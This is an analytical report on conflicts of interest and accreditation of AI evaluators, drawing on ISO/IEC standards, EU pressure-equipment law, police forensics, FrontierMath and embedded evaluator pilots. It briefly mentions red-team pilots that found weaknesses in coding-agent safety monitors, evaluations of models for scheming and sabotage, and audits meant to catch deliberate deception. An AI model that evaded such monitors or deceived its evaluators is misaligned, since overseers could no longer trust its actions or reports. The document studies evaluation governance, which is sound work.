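Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes two pilots in 2026 in which Apollo's staff tried to defeat monitors belonging to Anthropic and OpenAI. The monitors were Anthropic's auto mode, which allows or blocks a Claude Code agent's next action, and OpenAI's Codex auto-review. Apollo was building its own monitor with a similar function at the time.

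Under ISO/IEC 17025, Apollo could list this as a risk and propose controls. Under the 2026 inspection standard, Watcher looks very much like a "similar competitive item", which would prevent Apollo from inspecting monitors as a Type A body. As with the elevator firm's repair division, moving Watcher to a separate product team wouldn't change that, but moving it to a separate company might. Otherwise Apollo would be Type non-A.

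The effect on Apollo's findings is hard to predict. Apollo's fee gives it a reason to be lenient with a developer's monitor, while Watcher gives it a reason to find as many flaws as possible. An assessor couldn't assume that these incentives cancel out.

After the pilot, Apollo helped OpenAI fix the vulnerabilities Apollo had found. This benefits Codex users, since evaluators who find vulnerabilities are well placed to suggest fixes. But ISO/IEC 17065 would prohibit a certification body from doing this, because it would count as consultancy. ISO/IEC 17020 would probably prohibit it for a Type A inspection body too, while ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, has no such ban.

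The advice becomes a bigger problem if Apollo later assesses the repaired monitor, because it would be judging its own suggestions. Apollo could assign people who had no part in the repair, or wait before doing the assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announces a programme that places outside evaluators inside the company, lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the programme's protocols.

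Watcher is less of a problem when Apollo evaluates a model. In July 2026, Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Watcher doesn't compete with that model, so A.1b wouldn't obviously apply. Still, a finding that coding agents deceive their users would help sell Watcher, which monitors coding agents.

Some of the field's proposals are stricter than the standards on this point. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that organisations working inside a developer should have no "other significant commercial business" with it. Two short pilots might not count as significant, but a contract to run Watcher on all of OpenAI's coding agents surely would.

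One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, sits on Apollo's board as a "mission director", though he signed in a personal capacity. He is independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. He holds one of three seats, and a second mission director will join him if the board grows to six. Mission directors could oppose a lucrative contract that threatened Apollo's impartiality, but the other directors could outvote them two to one. Mission directors also have no equivalent of the impartiality committee's right to take a dispute to an accreditation body.

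### FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests AI models on advanced mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians and kept unpublished. Epoch announced it in November 2024, and the first four versions of the accompanying paper didn't mention OpenAI. Epoch had asked for permission to name the company but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about 25% of the problems. A fifth version, dated the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

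That acknowledgement did not cover who owned the problems or who could see the answers. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, raised those questions in early 2025. Contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

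Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in a reply to the post. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing its funding source or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming it, but hadn't done this systematically.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any developer's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch also said the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. This fits Besiroglu's account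 if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI, and it makes Epoch mostly responsible for the failure to tell contributors.

The table treats Epoch as a laboratory that tests models with these problems. No accreditation body has assessed it against any of these clauses.

| Fact | Requirement it bears on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paid for the benchmark | ISO/IEC 17025, 4.1.4: identify risks from relationships | Allowed, if Epoch's risk analysis includes it |
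| OpenAI owned the problems | ACCREDIA's refusal of testing equipment outside the laboratory's control | Doubtful, if a set of problems counts as equipment |
| OpenAI had the solutions to 250 problems | 4.1.5: show how the laboratory eliminates or minimises the risk | The holdout helps, once it exists |
| OpenAI promised only verbally not to train models on the problems | 4.1.5 | Epoch would have little to show an assessor |
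| The public didn't know who had paid | ISO/IEC 17065, 4.6: explain funding on request | Applies to certification bodies, and a general answer might not name OpenAI |
| Many contributors didn't know either | No direct requirement in any of the three standards | No finding |

The standards would have done least about the secrecy over OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, which upset people most. A laboratory doesn't have to publish a list of its clients, and toy makers would object if it did. That is reasonable when the client is buying a report on its own product. But FrontierMath was meant to compare competing developers, and one of them, OpenAI, owned the questions and had most of the answers. Readers needed to know that to interpret any score.

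The verbal promise was also weak. Several readers asked Epoch to get it in writing, though one contributor doubted this would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept its word. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from the problems without training on them, for example by testing several versions of a model on them and developing the one that scores best.

A holdout set is a better control because it depends less on the client's honesty. However, when the controversy began, Epoch's lead mathematician said it was still developing the set, so the main safeguard was unfinished when OpenAI announced o3. He personally believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

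Even a finished holdout set of 50 problems would let Epoch detect only a large gain from having the solutions. Suppose a model solves 63 of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, or 25%. If the holdout problems are equally hard and the model has gained nothing from the solutions, it should solve 12 or 13 of them. By chance it might solve only eight or nine. Epoch could be fairly confident that something was wrong only if the model solved about six or fewer. OpenAI can also see the 50 questions, so it could have its own mathematicians solve them.

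### Epoch's current funding

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Telling contributors beforehand matters more than apologizing afterwards because those who object can decline the work.

Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the organization still works for developers. It lists a data audit of FrontierMath and a verifier for a related set of open problems, both for OpenAI in 2026, as well as an evaluation of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark in January 2026, so Epoch has been testing one client's system on a benchmark partly controlled by a competitor. The laboratory standard would allow this, but Epoch's risk analysis should cover both companies' interests.

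When choosing projects, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its partners. This is a good argument for charging fees in general, because an evaluator that works free for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is using donors' money to subsidise that company.

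The page doesn't list how much each client pays, so readers can't calculate OpenAI's share of Epoch's income. Listed donations with stated amounts total $26.7 million for 2026, and one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $26.1 million of that, or 98%. The largest grant may cover several years, but Epoch depends heavily on one donor. Giving up developers' fees wouldn't change that, although Coefficient Giving doesn't sell the models that Epoch tests.

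Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. But ISO/IEC counts anyone who invests in the object being assessed as a first party to the assessment. If the portfolio included shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Epoch would have a small financial interest in a good result for the co-mathematician. It could easily avoid this by not investing in companies whose models it evaluates.

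### One client with 60% of the income

Suppose an evaluator earns €5 million a year from four developers, the only ones that could hire it. The largest, Developer A, pays €3 million, or 60%. A laboratory with the same income has 400 clients that each pay €12,500. Suppose also that a harsh report makes a client ten percentage points more likely to leave.

| | Evaluator | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
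| Lost yearly income if the largest client leaves | €3 million | €12,500 |
| Expected yearly loss from one harsh report on that client | €300,000 | €1,250 |
| Extra spending needed from the other clients to replace it | 150% | 0.25% |

The laboratory's director can ignore €1,250, but €300,000 might pay for two or three researchers, so the evaluator's director would notice it. If the evaluator's costs are €4.8 million a year, losing Developer A would leave it short by about €233,000 a month, and a reserve of €1.4 million would cover the shortfall for six months.

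Part of the difference comes from the 60% share, and a laboratory can have a client that large too. A laboratory that lost €3 million would also be in serious trouble, but it could look for 240 new customers among the thousands of companies that need tests. The evaluator has nobody new to approach, so it would have to persuade the other three developers to raise their combined spending from €2 million to €5 million, and they may have heard why Developer A left.

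The three standards don't limit the share of income that can come from one client. An evaluator with few clients could not meet a low limit without funding from outside the industry. If four clients provide all its income, the largest provides at least 25%, which would exceed a 20% cap.

One assessor could still decide that an evaluator earning 60% of its revenue from one client fails clause 4.1.4 of the 2026 inspection standard despite its controls, while another might accept the same controls at 80%.

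The toy laboratory's sample codes and outside retests would be hard to use inside a developer's offices. A better control would be a contract that requires Developer A to pay in full whatever the findings and to give 12 months' notice before leaving. The notice period and the reserve together would give the evaluator about 18 months to adjust, though Developer A could still pressure the evaluator by threatening to leave.

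Developer A might also find it hard to replace the evaluator. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. BRE had a similar advantage, but its clients needed the cladding test. The Forum describes AI developers as choosing when to engage assessors and how deeply, so a developer that can't find a more lenient evaluator may commission less evaluation.

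### Whether developers should pay

The best argument for fees is that they could fund more evaluations than donations do. Developers have far more money than donors have so far given to evaluators, and they need more evaluations as they release more models. The Frontier Model Forum, which has an interest in the matter, says the field can't reach the depth and scale required without clear economic models. An evaluator with regular fees can also hire permanent staff instead of waiting for the next grant.

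Supporters of fees also say that a paid contract creates duties both sides can enforce. Apollo's current agreement with OpenAI shows what such terms can achieve. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

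But an evaluator can get written rights without a fee. Transluce, a nonprofit in the same OpenAI programme, accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions and a ban on publishing results for internal-only models. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Contracts therefore matter a great deal, but the main argument for fees has to be scale. With or without a fee, the evaluator and the developer owe their contractual duties to each other, and a member of the public who relies on the report usually can't enforce them.

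The main objection is that developers choose their own evaluators. A developer can hire evaluators whose methods suit it and drop those whose findings hurt it, without asking for a softer report. It can also influence what they examine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. One of the principles gives OpenAI time to fix problems they find before publication. Allowing time to fix a security hole is sensible, but the company under assessment shouldn't be the only one to decide which areas matter.

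Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, complained that auditors need employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). His complaint about access applies equally to evaluators that don't charge. OpenAI chose Transluce too, and must approve each member of Transluce's team.

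Despite its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo has said publicly that the terms of the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer it works with closely. But complaining about access is easier than publishing a finding that could delay a model's release, and Apollo hasn't yet published its reports from the pilot.

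The objection to fees is strongest when the company that pays the evaluator also chooses it. Developers could keep paying, for example into a pooled fund, while someone else chose the evaluator.

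## Evaluators that belong to a developer or a government

A developer can use its own staff instead of hiring an evaluator, and the inspection standard allows for this. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, ISO/IEC lists parent organisations and regulatory authorities among those that inspection bodies work for. A developer's own team would be Type non-A, the class for every inspection body that doesn't meet the Type A independence rules. The government institutes that evaluate AI models would probably be Type non-A too, although they take no fees from developers.

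EU product law and British policing have both had to decide how far to trust inspectors whose employer has a stake in the result.

### User inspectorates for pressure equipment

A chemical company with hundreds of pressure vessels may know them better than any outside inspector. Under the EU's Pressure Equipment Directive (2014/68/EU), a member state can let such a company's own inspectors do some of the work of a notified body, a government-designated outside assessor. The Directive calls these company inspectors a user inspectorate.

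According to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a user inspectorate must have its own legal personality, although it belongs to the company's group. Its reporting lines must ensure and demonstrate its impartiality. The inspectorate, its top managers and its assessors may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the equipment they assess. Their pay may not depend on how many assessments they do or what they find.

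The ban on maintenance applies to the whole inspectorate, so one inspector couldn't service a vessel and have a colleague inspect it. The hospital's elevator inspectors might try that arrangement with elevators.

A user inspectorate can work only for its own group, and only the group's sites can use the equipment it has assessed. That equipment can't carry the CE marking, which manufacturers put on products that meet EU requirements. If the inspectorate passes an unsafe pressure vessel, the vessel stays on the group's premises, where an explosion would wreck the group's own plant. The company therefore has a strong reason to want honest inspections, but its workers and neighbours share the danger and didn't choose the inspector.

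The Directive also limits which assessment procedures, known as modules, a user inspectorate can use. It may use A2 and C2, in which it checks finished equipment at random intervals, and F and G, in which it examines every item. It can't use module B, which is for approving a design or type, or modules such as D, E and H, which are for approving and monitoring a manufacturer's quality system.

Governments also oversee these inspectorates. A member state must tell the European Commission which inspectorates it has authorised and which sites they cover, and the Commission can ask the state to withdraw an authorisation. An inspectorate must tell the national authority whenever it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate, so officials can see whether it ever rules against the group it belongs to. ISO/IEC 17020, by contrast, makes confidentiality the default.

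### Accredited in-house bodies

A manufacturer's own inspectors raise a harder problem, because its products go to people outside the company. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) sets out model provisions for EU laws on particular products. Its Article R21 covers accredited in-house bodies, which assess products for the company they belong to.

One reason the European Commission gives for allowing in-house bodies is that manufacturers often have very well equipped laboratories and are sometimes more competent than certain outside bodies. It also says that an in-house body must do only conformity assessment and must be independent of the company's commercial, design and production units.

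Under Article R21, the in-house body must be a separate and distinct part of the company and serve only that company. It may not take part in designing, producing, supplying, installing, using or maintaining the products it assesses. It must also show the national accreditation body that its reporting lines protect its impartiality.

An in-house body can work only under modules A1, A2, C1 and C2, in which it tests or checks products while the manufacturer controls production. The European Commission describes these modules as an additional option for legislators, so a manufacturer can use its in-house body only where the law on its product allows this. In-house bodies cannot carry out type examination, approve quality systems or work under the modules for verifying every item. User inspectorates can verify every item, perhaps because their mistakes affect only their own group.

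| Question | User inspectorate | Accredited in-house body | Type non-A body, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need its own legal personality? | Yes | No, but it must be a separate part of the company | No, it need only be identifiable |
| Can one inspector maintain what a colleague inspects? | No | No | Yes, with adequate safeguards |
| Whom can it work for? | Its own group | Its own company | Anyone |
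| Can outsiders use what it has assessed? | No | Yes | No restriction |
| Which procedures are closed to it? | Type examination and quality-system approval | The same, plus verification of every item | None, unless a scheme or law closes them |

An in-house body under Article R21 closely resembles the old Type B. ISO dropped that class, but EU law still requires the same separation. An accreditation body will have to check that separation against the law, because a "Type non-A" certificate doesn't establish it.

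### Police crime-scene units

When a police force's own forensic staff examine a burglary, their employer has a stake in the conclusion because it wants someone convicted. The independence classes fit this conflict badly, because they mostly concern ties to the item inspected, such as designing, selling or maintaining it, and the police have no such ties to a crime scene.

Under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, UKAS put every body that examines incident scenes in Type C. UKAS's *Accreditation of bodies carrying out incident scene examination* (2023) says the reason is the importance of demonstrating independence, particularly where examiners and investigators belong to the same organisation. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for Surrey Police and its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for Eurofins, a commercial forensic firm, both show a Type C body. Even before Type non-A existed,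 therefore, a defence lawyer couldn't tell from the type alone whether an examiner worked for the police.

UKAS relies on safeguards inside the unit, such as reporting lines, a code of conduct and regular reviews of the strategy for each case. It also warns about information that could bias an examiner. For example, an examiner may search a lodger's room more carefully than the other rooms after hearing that detectives suspect the lodger.

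Units must also collect results from cases with a known answer, for example by having different staff examine the same mock-up scene. UKAS requires these results as evidence that the whole process works, but a unit could also check for bias by telling two examiners different stories about the same scene. Similarly, an AI evaluation team could have its staff test a model whose faults it knew, and tell only some of them that a release depended on the result.

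England and Wales are also an example of a state requiring accreditation of its own inspectors. Version 2 of the Forensic Science Regulator's code required accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020 for scene work by April 2027. According to the Incident Examination Specialist Group's *IESG 2026 03 24 Minutes* (2026), the Regulator planned to replace this with a first milestone related to staff training and competence. The dates for later milestones were still under review. The group's *IESG 2025 06 17 Minutes* (2025) records that the Metropolitan Police, Britain's largest force, had asked to give up its crime-scene accreditation under the first version of the code.

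The Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire forces went further than the milestone required and applied for assessment against the full version 2 requirements. UKAS spent three days reviewing about 15 case files from their six sites and made only recommendations, according to the Incident Examination Specialist Group. The assessors did not observe any live scenes, so they could check examiners' records but not what detectives had said to the examiners at the scene.

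A staged approach may be sensible for police forces that can't spare their examiners for competence tests. But a government that found its own AI institute failing an independence rule might be able to change the rule, whereas a commercial laboratory that finds accreditation difficult can't change the law that requires it.

### A developer's internal evaluation team

Frontier developers typically have internal teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards meant to contain them, according to the Frontier Model Forum. These teams know the models and can start assessing them during training.

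Such a team could seek accreditation as a laboratory if it only reported scores. ISO/IEC 17025 has no independence classes that would exclude it, just as it has none that would exclude the instrument maker that calibrates its own kind of products. Assessors who followed the Italian criteria would refuse accreditation if the team's manager reported to the head of model training, since model training would be the equivalent of the production department.

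If the team also judged whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, it would be acting as a Type non-A inspection body. Using NATA's worksheet, an assessor would check that the team is identifiable within the company, that it has an internal agreement for its work, and that its technical managers have overall authority over access to the resources it needs. For an AI team, those resources include computing power and versions of the model without safeguards. If the training department can take the team's processors a week before a release, the team's managers don't really have that authority.

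The rule that one person can't both design and inspect the same item is harder to apply to a model than to a tank. A researcher who writes training examples to make a model refuse questions about weapons has helped design it, so she shouldn't judge whether it refuses them. Another researcher, who never worked on training, may still shape the model if the training department later uses her test as a target. She could reasonably stay on the inspection if she kept a second set of questions from the training staff.

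The rule also wouldn't stop two researchers from each training half of a model's safeguards and then evaluating the other's half, and the hospital's inspectors could use the same loophole.

Pay could be the most awkward subject, because developers often pay staff partly in shares, which could breach the standard's rule on inspectors' pay. An evaluator with $1 million in shares would lose $20,000 if her finding delayed a release and the share price fell by 2%, whereas the toy analyst stood to lose €300. The developer could pay its evaluators in cash or have them sell their shares on a fixed schedule. EU law might not cover this problem, because a share grant doesn't formally depend on the result of any one assessment.

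Accreditation would still be useful for such a team, because outsiders would have checked that its staff were competent in the listed activities, followed documented methods and kept the original data when they changed a record. A manager who wanted a lower score could no longer replace the old one without breaking a rule, and an assessor could check for this.

But a reader of the report wouldn't learn whether the evaluators had also trained the model, because the non-A class covers evaluators who did and evaluators who didn't. The reader also wouldn't learn what the developer had left out, because the developer is the evaluators' client and decides what to publish. If the evaluators wrote twelve reports and the developer published nine, it could truthfully describe all nine as the work of an accredited body. The standard also doesn't stop a client from releasing a model that failed, and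 no authority would hear of the failure, whereas a user inspectorate would report it to one.

Developers' vocabulary can add to the confusion. The Frontier Model Forum's account of third-party assessment says that open-ended work can also involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original assessments. Under the ISO/IEC definitions this is first-party work, however separate the assessors are, because the model's provider employs them.

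### Outside evaluators inside a developer

Evaluators from outside a developer can do first-party work too. The Frontier Model Forum says one function of outside assessors is to supplement a developer's own staff. In this role, they design tests for internal use or add capacity at busy times, and focus less on checking the developer's claims. If the developer directs them, they are in much the same position as its employees.

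The inspection standard treats help from an outside inspector as a purchase. According to NATA, an accredited body that uses one remains responsible for the results and for any decision on conformity. It should use outside inspectors only in exceptional circumstances. Under the same approach, if an outside evaluator's findings go into a developer's own report, the evaluator is a supplier and the developer is responsible for the conclusion.

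The published 2026 arrangements (METR's at Anthropic, and Apollo's and Transluce's at OpenAI) are more independent than this, because each evaluator planned to publish its own findings. It is less clear whether their contracts gave the developers the kind of influence over an outcome that clause A.1d forbids for Type A bodies.

NATA's five examples of such influence are a useful test, although NATA wrote them with common owners in mind.

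| Power over the inspection | Published term or event | Does it give the developer control? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence who does the work | OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team | Yes, if it can refuse people for reasons other than security |
| Influence decisions on conformity | METR kept sole control of its conclusions | No |
| Influence an individual inspector's pay | None published, though Anthropic offered a METR team member a job | No, but a job offer creates a similar risk |
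| Influence payment for the job | OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's pilot | No, if the amount doesn't depend on the findings |
| Change working practices during the job | Anthropic dropped a planned check during METR's assessment | Over what METR examined, but not over what it concluded |

On a strict reading, the first row could disqualify Transluce from Type A status for this pilot, because the clause covers the ability to influence an outcome, even if OpenAI never rejected anyone. That seems too strict if the approval is a security check. A nuclear plant can turn away an elevator inspector who fails its background check without controlling the inspection. It would have some control if it could reject the one inspector known for failing elevators with worn ropes. A contract could separate the two cases by limiting refusals to listed security grounds and letting the evaluator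 publish how many people the developer had refused.

Limited access is also compatible with an independent conclusion, as long as the evaluator can disclose the limits. If a developer withholds its training records and the evaluator reports this, readers can discount the conclusion. A developer that can withhold the records and also forbid any mention of it controls how readers interpret the report, even if it never changes the findings. Whether the evaluator can disclose such limits is therefore probably the best test of independence. Transluce's pilot passes this test for refused requests, but not for OpenAI's internal-only models, whose results Transluce can't publish.

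A developer could also gain control through daily instructions that aren't in any contract. For example, an OpenAI manager might ask a visiting team to skip the longest tests because someone else needed the machines, and a week later ask it to start with a different model. Each request might be reasonable, but after four months of them the manager would have planned the assessment. NATA expects an inspection body's records to include all the customer's verbal instructions. If the team had written them down, an assessor could read them in order and see who had been in charge.

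The evaluators also depend on what the developer shows them. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 requires an inspection body's procedures to cover, to the extent appropriate, how it verifies information from a client. An embedded team can do this fairly well if it can search the company's logs itself, but a team that receives only a prepared extract is mostly checking evidence the developer selected.

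### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. Neither depends on developers' fees, so a developer can't threaten their income as it could threaten Apollo's.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, counts evaluations by governments as independent. It says third-party evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. That fairly describes the institute's position towards any one developer, but its government also buys and uses AI models, wants an AI industry and may regulate it.

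Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Best Practice* presents shared evaluation methods as a way to build trust and "support confident adoption". Better measurement can serve that aim honestly, since a buyer who knows a model's weaknesses can use it more safely. But an institute that regularly found models unfit for use would make adoption harder.

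Regulation could leave the AI Security Institute (AISI) judging its own rules. AISI says governments have a significant role in defining the thresholds beyond which AI would pose unacceptable risks, and that it has begun to identify thresholds itself. If Parliament made AISI's thresholds law, AISI might find it hard to conclude from its own tests that they were set wrongly. AISI also sees itself as a constructive partner that helps developers improve their safeguards. Telling a developer which attack succeeded only explains a finding, but designing the repair and then testing it would be consultancy, as it was for Apollo.

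### The institute, the department or the state

Whether a government institute can be Type A depends largely on which organisation counts as its legal entity. An inspection body must be a legal entity or a defined part of one. According to NATA's summary, a note adds that a governmental inspection body is a legal entity because of its governmental status. This leaves unclear whether "governmental inspection body" means an office with its own budget or the ministry around it.

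Under the wording in NATA's comparison of the two editions, each answer leads to a different result. The ban on purchase and use also covers similar competitive items, so a government can't avoid it by using one developer's model while its institute inspects a rival's.

| Legal entity | Effect of purchases and use | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | Other departments are separate entities, and their purchases count only if a link to them could influence an inspection | Type A is possible if the institute's own use of models doesn't count |
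| The department | Any use of such models in the department breaches A.1c, and no safeguard can cure that | Non-A |
| The state | Any ministry's use, including the army's, breaches A.1c | Non-A |

Treating the whole state as the entity would be too broad. Unless the 2012 exception for a body's own needs still applies, a government elevator inspectorate could never be Type A, because some ministry always has elevators.

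Treating the institute as the entity has the opposite problem. The note was probably meant to spare public inspectorates from producing incorporation papers. If it also established that they were independent, a government could get Type A status for an office that takes orders from a minister, while a developer's evaluation team could never claim to be separate from the developer.

The department is the most sensible choice when a minister controls the institute's budget and appoints its head. An assessor from NATA, which may examine a whole legal entity, could then ask which officials are responsible for AI growth and whether they see draft reports.

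Clause A.1a is a problem whichever entity an assessor picks, because the parties involved now include purchasers and regulators. An institute that takes instructions from a government isn't independent of that government when the government buys the model or regulates its maker. If the government has done neither, A.1a may not be an obstacle, so AISI could in principle be independent for one model and not for another. Both institutes would be safer claiming only Type non-A.

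The standard does least to address conflicts of interest that come from promoting an industry. It bars the rest of a Type A body's legal entity from activities ranging from design to maintenance, but not from promotion. A minister who has just announced a large investment by a developer could therefore oversee the institute that evaluates the developer's models without breaching A.1c. The institute would have to list this as a threat to its impartiality and show how it manages the threat, and an assessor would have to judge whether that was enough.

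The choice of legal entity also affects how well the standard protects developers' confidential information. If AISI is its own entity, passing a developer's confidential results to a ministry that is negotiating a purchase is a disclosure, which requires the developer's agreement or a legal basis. If the entity is the state, passing them on is arguably not a disclosure. Developers that share unreleased models would be wise to settle this in the agreement rather than rely on the standard.

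A reader can't easily predict which way a government's interests would push a result. Officials choosing a model want to know its faults, but may prefer not to once they have bought it. A ministry that promotes AI has a reason to welcome mild findings, while one seeking new powers may prefer alarming ones. The pressure on a developer's own team is easier to predict, because the developer usually wants to release the model.

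### Different evaluators with the same label

All the evaluators in the table below would probably be Type non-A.

| Evaluator | Who directs the inspectors | Their tie to the model | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate evaluation unit inside a developer | The developer | Their employer sells it | The developer |
| Researchers who test each other's work | The developer | They helped to build it | The developer |
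| An outside team that takes daily instructions | The developer | They work for its maker | The developer |
| An outside evaluator that sells a competing product | The evaluator | They compete with it | The evaluator, subject to redactions |
| A government institute | A government | Their government may buy, promote or regulate it | The government, subject to its agreements with developers |

Readers most need to know whether the inspectors answer to the maker of the model, to a buyer or regulator, or to neither. The old classes didn't show this either. PJLA's *LF 56 Inspection* reproduces the 2012 wording for Type C, which covered first-party inspections, second-party inspections or both. A separate team at a developer and an institute that inspected only for its own government might both have been Type B. Bringing back Type B would restore the separation between inspectors and builders,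 but readers still wouldn't know whom the inspectors answer to.

Publication rights matter nearly as much for AI models, because outsiders can't examine an unreleased model themselves. The independence classes have never covered these rights, yet a government institute that can publish a bad result without the developer's consent is more useful to the public than one that can only send it to ministers, even if both have the same ties to the industry.

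## Proposals to accredit AI evaluators, and the independence rules they would add

Several proposals and laws from 2025 and 2026 would set impartiality rules for AI evaluators that go beyond the ISO/IEC standards. Most use the term "auditing" for the evaluators' work. They range from a paper that proposes a regulator for AI auditors to an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028.

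### Stricter independence for deeper audits

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would have outside auditors check developers' safety and security claims against non-public information. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and Transluce contributed to the paper, so some of its rules would apply to its own contributors.

Under the proposal, auditors would hold no direct financial stake in a company they audit. Audit firms would avoid relying heavily on any one client and would separate auditing from consulting. Developers couldn't tie payment to the audit's result. ISO/IEC 17025 would instead let a laboratory manage each of these conflicts of interest as a risk.

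The rule on financial stakes has an exception, because many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. A lead auditor could not own shares in the company under audit, but other team members would only have to disclose theirs. Former employees of a private developer often can't sell their shares quickly, so a full ban would exclude some well-qualified people. However, the lead auditor may have to rely on a shareholder's tests if nobody else on the team can do them. Brundage and colleagues also note that a lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does the work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

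The independence rules are stricter for deeper audits. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Typical audit | Independence conditions | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing one system remotely, with limited internal information | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Accredited auditors, cooling-off periods, income from several clients, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
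| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access | The developer doesn't pay; an oversight body sees unredacted reports | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks meant to catch deliberate deception | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

Under ISO/IEC 17020, by contrast, every inspection body must meet the same impartiality requirements, however deep its inspection goes. Scaling the rules to the depth of the audit makes sense on cost, because few evaluators could afford elaborate safeguards for a three-week test. But auditors at AAL-1 rely most on what the developer tells them, so they have the least evidence to counter any wish to please the developer. Newspaper readers are also unlikely to notice which level an audit reached.

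Brundage and colleagues depart most firmly from the ISO/IEC standards by requiring that someone other than the developer pay for the audit. This requirement applies only at AAL-3 and AAL-4, which they didn't consider feasible in January 2026. For audits at lower levels, they asked for urgent research on other ways to pay and wanted progress by the end of 2026.

### A regulator for AI auditors

The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States and was created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would be a nonprofit that sets standards, accredits auditors and inspects their work. A government would give final approval to the standards.

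An accreditation body already does much of this, but the new regulator could also fine auditors, which UKAS can't do, or refer serious cases for enforcement. The regulator might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would help with work like METR's November assessment.

To keep the regulator impartial, Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also want more than one government to help appoint the board. They don't say how much of the funding should come from auditors. If most of it did, the regulator would have the same conflict of interest as UKAS.

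### Laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Epoch AI, which invests in AI stocks, probably couldn't audit Google if it held shares in Alphabet. Free tokens from the developer are harder to classify because they benefit the evaluator without giving it a stake in the developer.

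The May text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), also requires the developer to give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. No accreditation standard could create this right. The audit report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have. The developer then has 30 days to remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security and publish the report.

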